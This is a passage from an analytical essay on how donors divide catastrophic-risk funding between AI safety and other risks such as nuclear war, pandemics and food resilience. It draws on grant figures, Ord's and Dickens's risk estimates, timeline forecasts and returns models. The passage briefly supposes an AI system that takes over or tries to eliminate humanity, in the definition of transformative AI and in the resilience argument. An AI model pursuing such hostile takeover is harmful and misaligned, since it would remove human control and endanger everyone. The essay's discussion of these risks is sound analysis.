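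It is uncertain how broadly Founders Pledge will spend that money. Its programme's main categories are AI, biosecurity and conflict between great powers, but it also has an experimental category that includes "cross-hazard resilience". Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants from October 2026, none of them for general preparedness. One gives $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear risks, and the other two give $150,000 in total to reduce the chance that a conflict or accident in space leads to nuclear war.

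Founders Pledge has also lost some of its experience outside AI. It appointed Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former diplomat, to lead the programme, and promised in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* to continue work on great powers, AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Christian Ruhl, who had researched ways to stop a nuclear war after it starts, helped lead the fund into 2026. By September neither was on the programme's staff list. The list named Matt Lerner, the head of the whole research team, along with a researcher who had previously worked mostly on AI risks and a research assistant.

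### Groups that cover some of the range

The Council on Strategic Risks has substantial money for both nuclear and biological work, so it easily meets the criteria for staff and funding. It is harder to show that it asks governments for measures that cover both risks, such as a national risk register. Longview and Open Philanthropy funded the two subjects separately, and a group can run two good programmes without advocating shared measures.

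The evidence that the Simon Institute works across many risks is older. It is mainly a 2023 UNDRR study, which the institute helped fund, of how human choices drive many different hazards. When García Martínez counted SFF's 2025 grants, he left the institute out of "other catastrophic risks", apparently because its work over the previous two years no longer fitted there. He classified the grants quickly, but his count is more recent than the UNDRR study.

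### Who follows up the American law?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the clearest example of a cross-hazard policy that advocates won. While Congress was considering the bill, the Federation of American Scientists published a post arguing that the government should regularly update and test its plans for such risks. Advocates need to stay involved after a law like this passes, because officials still have to decide who will fix any gaps an assessment identifies and find the money.

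The main public result so far is the assessment by RAND (2024). The researchers divided the work by hazard, with one specialist covering asteroids and comets, two covering nuclear war and three covering supervolcanoes. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. Considering the same kinds of harm for each hazard makes it easier to compare a pandemic with an eruption, even when nobody can give a reliable probability for either.

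In September 2024, Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress met representatives of RAND and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to discuss how to carry out the law. RAND published its assessment afterwards, at least nine months past the law's deadline for a report to Congress, and the Department of Homeland Security based its own report on it. According to Founders Pledge, RAND emphasised that the government needed to do much more to understand and manage these risks.

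Founders Pledge has sometimes given Global Shield too much credit. The Founders Pledge fundraising appeal *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits Global Shield with driving action in Congress that led to RAND's assessment. But Congress had required an assessment in December 2022, and the summit took place shortly before RAND published. The summit therefore can't explain why RAND did the work, though Global Shield may have helped to get the findings noticed.

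Its next achievement is more plausible. Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's continuity plans, which Founders Pledge considered outdated. These plans set out how agencies will keep doing their most important work if they lose buildings, staff or communications in a nuclear attack, a pandemic or a severe storm. The account comes from a funder with an interest in Global Shield's success. A review doesn't guarantee better plans, but it is a specific measure that an agency can carry out, and it covers many kinds of disaster.

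Few others seem to be following up the American law full-time, although one specialist, Tony Barrett, moved from GCRI to the Department of Homeland Security. The law doesn't require another report until about the end of 2033. Global Shield Australia has pointed out that Australia has no national risk assessment.

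## The arguments for concentrating on AI and for keeping a spread

People who favor concentrating on AI argue that it is more likely than anything else to cause human extinction, that time is short, that governments are listening now, and that AI affects every other risk. Most people who favor working on a spread of risks agree that AI is very dangerous, but they think the next dollar may do more good elsewhere because so few donors now fund work on other risks.

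### The likeliest cause of extinction

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, moved his giving to AI policy in late 2024 and assigned a probability to each step in his argument.

| Claim | Dickens's confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Natural risks are less concerning than risks that people create | 98% |
| Engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction | 95% |
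| Climate change is not a serious existential threat | 90% |
| Nuclear war is less of an extinction risk than AI | 85% |

These numbers measure his confidence in a ranking, not the size of any risk. Together, the lines on pandemics and nuclear war imply an 80 to 85 percent probability that AI outranks both. A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 50 percent.

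In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If those estimates are right, cutting the AI risk by 1 percent would do about as much for humanity's future as eliminating the nuclear risk.

Ord reviewed the same risks in a talk in early 2024. He thought nuclear risk had gone up because of the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and the collapse in funding for nuclear experts. He thought climate risk had gone down, because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less likely. A reader pointed out that scientists now expected more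 damage at each temperature, and Ord agreed that "mixed" might be a better summary. He also thought the picture was mixed for pandemics, since vaccines had arrived far faster than experts expected but chatbots might help people make pathogens, and for AI, since governments had started to act just as the largest technology companies had started to race.

None of Ord's odds had moved very far, and in 2020 he already put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. The size of the risks therefore doesn't easily explain why money shifted toward AI after 2023. The case for moving it then has to rest on something that did change, such as shorter timelines, governments that were readier to act, or more good AI projects.

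Defenders of a spread also raise a statistical objection, the optimiser's curse. When a donor picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate is probably highest partly because of error. A donor who puts everything into the apparent biggest threat may therefore miss the real one. This is a good reason to shrink the most speculative estimates, but doing so doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Ord puts the risk from AI at about three times that from pandemics, the next largest, so AI would still rank first even if his AI figure were double what it should be.

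Some people think the risks are far smaller. One participant in a forum discussion calculated a 0.004 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause extinction before 2100. Another replied that even slight doubt about the calculation would outweigh its result. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that a different model is right, and that model gives a 10 percent risk, this adds 0.1 percentage points, 25 times the original figure. But the same reply applies to other risks, and readers used it against a calculation that put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion.

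A bigger weakness in the argument from likelihood is that more money for the largest risk is poorly spent if it hardly reduces that risk. Dickens himself wrote that he saw no feasible plan for preventing extinction from AI, including the global ban on superintelligent AI that he favoured. He supported campaigning for the ban because the alternatives seemed worse.

### How much time is left?

AI has progressed very fast. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

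In a March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger explained that he had changed his mind about AI partly because new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most expert forecasters had predicted. Continued fast progress now looked to him like the default, though he added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has so far can drive a financial bubble. He didn't commit the organisation to a particular AI timeline, and it was spreading its AI grants across work that seemed useful in many possible futures.

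Ord defended similar caution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defined transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His middle estimate for its arrival was 2038, but his 80 percent range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He pointed out that people with a reputation for short timelines are often nearly as uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 28 percent during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, and 37 percent later.

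In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord gave reasons for expecting a longer wait for AGI. He said AI had improved most at tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and reinforce what worked. An AI learning to run a café profitably has no such check, and might have to run many unprofitable cafés first. The mathematical results since then are spectacular, but they don't settle whether AI can make similar progress on tasks that are harder to check, because proofs are among the easiest things to check.

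The argument from short timelines is strongest against slow projects. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Even if the loss were 50 percent, the project would still beat a quick alternative if it was more than twice as valuable before accounting for that loss.

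Ord was writing about work on AI, such as founding research fields and training future officials, so using his argument to defend food resilience or pandemic planning extends it. The extension seems reasonable. A country that finishes a plan for feeding itself in 2031 has that protection from then on, and on Ord's estimate it will probably need it for several years before AI transforms the world. But AI safety has an advantage that a food plan lacks, because Ord thought it was more neglected now than it would be later, so money spent on it early does more good. In some cases he expected this advantage to matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

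### Governments are listening now

Dickens used to be more pessimistic about AI policy than about technical research. By late 2024 he was 80 percent confident that policy was more promising, partly because worries about extinction had become fairly mainstream and politicians had shown some willingness to act on them. But governments can lose interest again. Ord observed that countries united against COVID-19 for only a few months before the response split along political lines, and that later spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. If political interest in AI is also brief, advocates should use it while it lasts.

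But COVID-19 is also an argument for working on subjects that officials are ignoring. A few months is not enough time to train specialists and work out a policy from nothing. One explanation Ord had heard for the poor performance of the World Health Organization and the American disease-control agency was that they had lost their crisis-management skills over decades without a crisis. That is only a hypothesis, but it fits the worry about nuclear experts who leave when their grants end.

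AI policy may need some of those experts. Ord thought the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that people were too quick to assume neither could check on the other. During the Cold War, each superpower wanted proof that the other was destroying its nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway where spy planes could see them. Countries might do something similar with AI chips. Ord argued that finding such solutions takes long thought, and that many people who now call AI verification impossible have given it less than a day.

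Supporters of concentrating on AI can reply that arms controllers can work on AI too, as some did for the Federation of American Scientists. That would keep their knowledge in use, but it would not keep anyone working on a successor to New START, and an AI treaty would be harder to reach between countries in a nuclear arms race.

### AI as a cause of other disasters

If AI makes pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war more likely, then making AI safer reduces all three risks, which is a reason to concentrate funding on AI safety. David Denkenberger of ALLFED uses the same premise to argue for resilience, even if AI timelines are short. Denkenberger noted that some experts on AI risk had recommended backup systems and rapid repair plans for critical infrastructure.

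The two conclusions are compatible, because prevention can fail and a food plan would still help after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. Some general protections are worthwhile even without a catastrophe. Ord was enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and pathogen-agnostic detection, partly because both also help with ordinary illnesses and give an attacker nothing useful.

The best reply is that resilience does little about the outcome that people like Dickens fear most, because an AI system trying to eliminate humanity could presumably attack the food stores too. How much resilience reduces AI risk therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from a hostile takeover and how much from disasters that leave survivors. Denkenberger did not estimate this split.

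### Could a preference for balance be a mistake?

Humanity has to survive every extinction risk, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first to 9 percent gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6 percent. Doubling the second to 80 percent gives only 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2 percent. The 5-point improvement does more good than the 40-point one because it applies to the worse risk.

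They then worked out the best way to divide a budget among risks. Their method divides the current chance of surviving each risk by how much that chance rises per dollar. Risks with lower results should get more money, and those with high enough results should get none. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have, and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. This tendency to spread money too evenly may explain some of the appeal of a balanced portfolio.

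When Elga presented the study on a forum, a reader objected that the effect is small at realistic odds, because the chance of surviving each risk is close to 100 percent and the reductions in risk nearly add up. The size of the effect depends on one's estimate of the risk from AI. Removing a percentage point of nuclear risk helps only if humanity also survives AI. That lowers its value by about a tenth if the risk from AI is 10 percent, and by half at Dickens's 50 percent.

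The model also assumes that the hundredth million dollars spent on a risk reduces it by as much as the first. If it doesn't, the best way to divide the money can be very different.

### A worked example

If two causes are equally promising and each extra dollar does less good than the one before, an equal split does the most good, as *Concave and convex altruism* explains. It is harder to say what to do when one cause matters more. A common approach is to suppose that the good done in each cause is w ln(x), where x is its funding, w is its importance and ln is the natural logarithm. For two causes, the total is:

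V = w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂)

If every doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of good, the next dollar does w/x of good, where x is the cause's current funding and w is proportional to the good each doubling does. So w reflects how much money can achieve as well as how bad the risk is. If w/x is higher in one cause than in the other, moving a dollar to it increases the total good. The best split therefore makes w/x equal in both, which means funding each cause in proportion to its w.

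In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explained why returns might follow this pattern. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost $10 million to solve as problems that cost $1 million, and that the more expensive ones are no more valuable on average. After solving the cheaper ones, the field has to spend ten times as much for the same benefit. The pattern depends on a wide range of difficulties and on no single discovery that far outweighs the rest, and it may not hold when a field is new or nearly exhausted.

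In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), García Martínez estimated that AI received $29.4 million and risks other than AI and biology received $0.16 million. If that split were the best one, w would be about 183 times as large for AI as for those other risks. This is only an illustration, because the fund's assessors judged individual projects and nobody chose a ratio.

The ratio is high but not absurd for someone who cares only about existential risk. By Ord's estimates, AI is 50 times as dangerous as nuclear war and climate change together. If doubling the money removed the same fraction of each risk, the best ratio would be 50 to 1, and the other risks would have received about $0.58 million, or $420,000 more than they did. That difference is small for SFF but was 14 times its grant to ALLFED that year.

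Counting other funders' money changes the comparison. The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s figures for 2025 add up to about $535 million, with some overlap, while Benjamin Todd estimated all nuclear philanthropy in early 2024 at perhaps $30 million. ALLFED's budget after its cuts was probably about $0.8 million. The last column of the table uses a different assumption about returns, explained below.

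| Comparison | Implied importance of AI, logarithmic returns | Implied importance of AI, slower decline |
|---|---|---|
| SFF 2025, best estimate | 183 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| SFF 2025, least for AI and most for other risks | 96 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| SFF 2025, most for AI and least for other risks | 1,021 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| AI funders against all nuclear philanthropy | 18 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| AI funders against ALLFED | 670 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

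Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If importance is proportional to those odds, the next dollar for AI is still worth more than five times the next dollar for nuclear policy (100 ÷ 18). But if food resilience could do as much good per doubling as nuclear policy, the next dollar for ALLFED would be worth almost seven times the next dollar for AI (670 ÷ 100). So a donor could accept every argument about the danger of AI and still fund ALLFED. The logarithmic model probably exaggerates this advantage, because ALLFED's field may still be too small for Cotton-Barratt's pattern to hold. For example, an extra $10,000 can achieve nothing if a team is still too small to run an experiment.

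It is also debatable whether a donor should try to correct everyone else's choices. Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* imagines ten people who each invest $1 million and share the profits. Nine buy only stocks. If the tenth wants the whole fund to be 30 percent bonds, she should put all her money into bonds, even though she prefers stocks.

One reader thought it was uncooperative for donors to offset each other's choices. Suppose half of a hundred investors want only stocks and half want an equal mix of stocks and bonds. If each invests according to their own view, the fund ends up 75 percent in stocks, which is a fair compromise. If the second half buy only bonds to offset the first, the fund is split equally and the second half get everything they wanted. Donors who expected to be offset would also have a reason to hide their grants. Others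 replied that a donor who looks for neglected causes is already responding to what everyone else funds, and should consider the total amount spent worldwide, not just the percentages at one foundation.

The second column of ratios assumes that returns diminish more slowly. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used logarithmic returns by default for its grantmaking, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's spending with a gentler curve, on which the next dollar does w/x^0.375 of good. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* explained that on this curve, a 10 percent increase in spending makes the next dollar a little under 4 percent less valuable. With logarithmic returns, the drop is about 9 percent.

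The implied importance of AI at SFF then falls from 183 to 183^0.375, or about 7. Anyone who thought AI was about seven times as important as the other risks could defend the same split. The gentler curve comes from global health charities, which can spend very large sums on the same programmes, so it may be a poor guide to a research field with a few dozen people. But the calculation shows that most of the disagreement could be about how quickly good projects run out, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risks.

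Estimates of what the next dollar would achieve also miss some of the best grants. Berger wrote that many of these appeared only after his staff had recruited a founder or helped to start an organisation. In 2019 his organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained software engineers for AI safety. Its first class had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several classes a year of around 100 people each. The grant was a success for AI safety, but it also supports the case for small, early grants in areas that look unpromising, which today would include several risks other than AI.

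### What would send the money back?

It could make sense to move money back toward other risks if AI progress slowed for years, governments took over most AI safety funding, the remaining proposals got worse, or another risk grew. The last of these reasons has had little effect so far. By early 2024 Ord thought nuclear risk was rising, but the largest funder still stayed out of nuclear policy.

Hardly anyone has said in advance what evidence would justify returning to a broader focus. 80,000 Hours planned to identify warning signs but named none when it announced its new strategy. One reader suggested publicly committing to return if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. No major funder appears to have adopted a rule like that. Coefficient has traditionally aimed to get the same good from the last dollar in every fund, so it should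 move money back without such a rule, but only if its staff notice that the returns have changed.

A fall in AI investment would probably be a poor reason to shift resources away from AI safety. Todd argued in 2024 that AI share prices could crash while the technology kept improving, for example if revenue merely failed to double in a year. He thought a 50 percent fall might lengthen his AI timelines by a couple of years but would barely change how much he wanted to spend on AI safety.

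In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) hoped a crash would make effective altruists reconsider their focus, much as the failure of FTX had led to soul-searching. A reader replied that even if most experts think current methods are unlikely to produce AGI, many of them could still put the chance at 10 percent, which would be enough to justify the work. The reply is reasonable, but a 10 percent chance is very hard to rule out, so by this standard almost no evidence would end the focus on AI.

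A funder can, however, adjust its split by degrees. In the logarithmic example, a funder that became half as worried about AI would halve its w. The best ratio would drop from 183 to about 91, and the other risks would get twice as much money, or $0.32 million at SFF in 2025. A funder could make adjustments of this size every year without deciding that it had been wrong about AI.

A crash might leave less money for everyone. Much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on technology shares, including Good Ventures' remaining investment in Meta and other donors' stakes in Anthropic. Todd warned that donors' capital could halve. Suppose a foundation gives away $100 million a year, $90 million for AI and $10 million for other risks, and its budget drops to $50 million. To keep giving $10 million to the other risks, it would have to spend 20 percent of its new budget on them, double their old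 share.

An AI market crash would do the most harm to groups that now depend on AI grants. ORCG, for example, could plan a year ahead only for its AI projects, so it would have little other work to fall back on. Todd expected layoffs and lost morale, and thought that people who had warned loudly about AI might look like alarmists, which would make new laws harder to pass. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, by contrast, argues that a crash would weaken the AI companies and give campaigners a chance to restrict them, but that the AI safety community is badly placed to take that chance because many of its leading people work inside institutions.

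Funding can return much faster than people can. ALLFED's funding from SFF recovered in 2026, without any slowdown in AI, after Dustin Moskovitz joined the round as a second donor.
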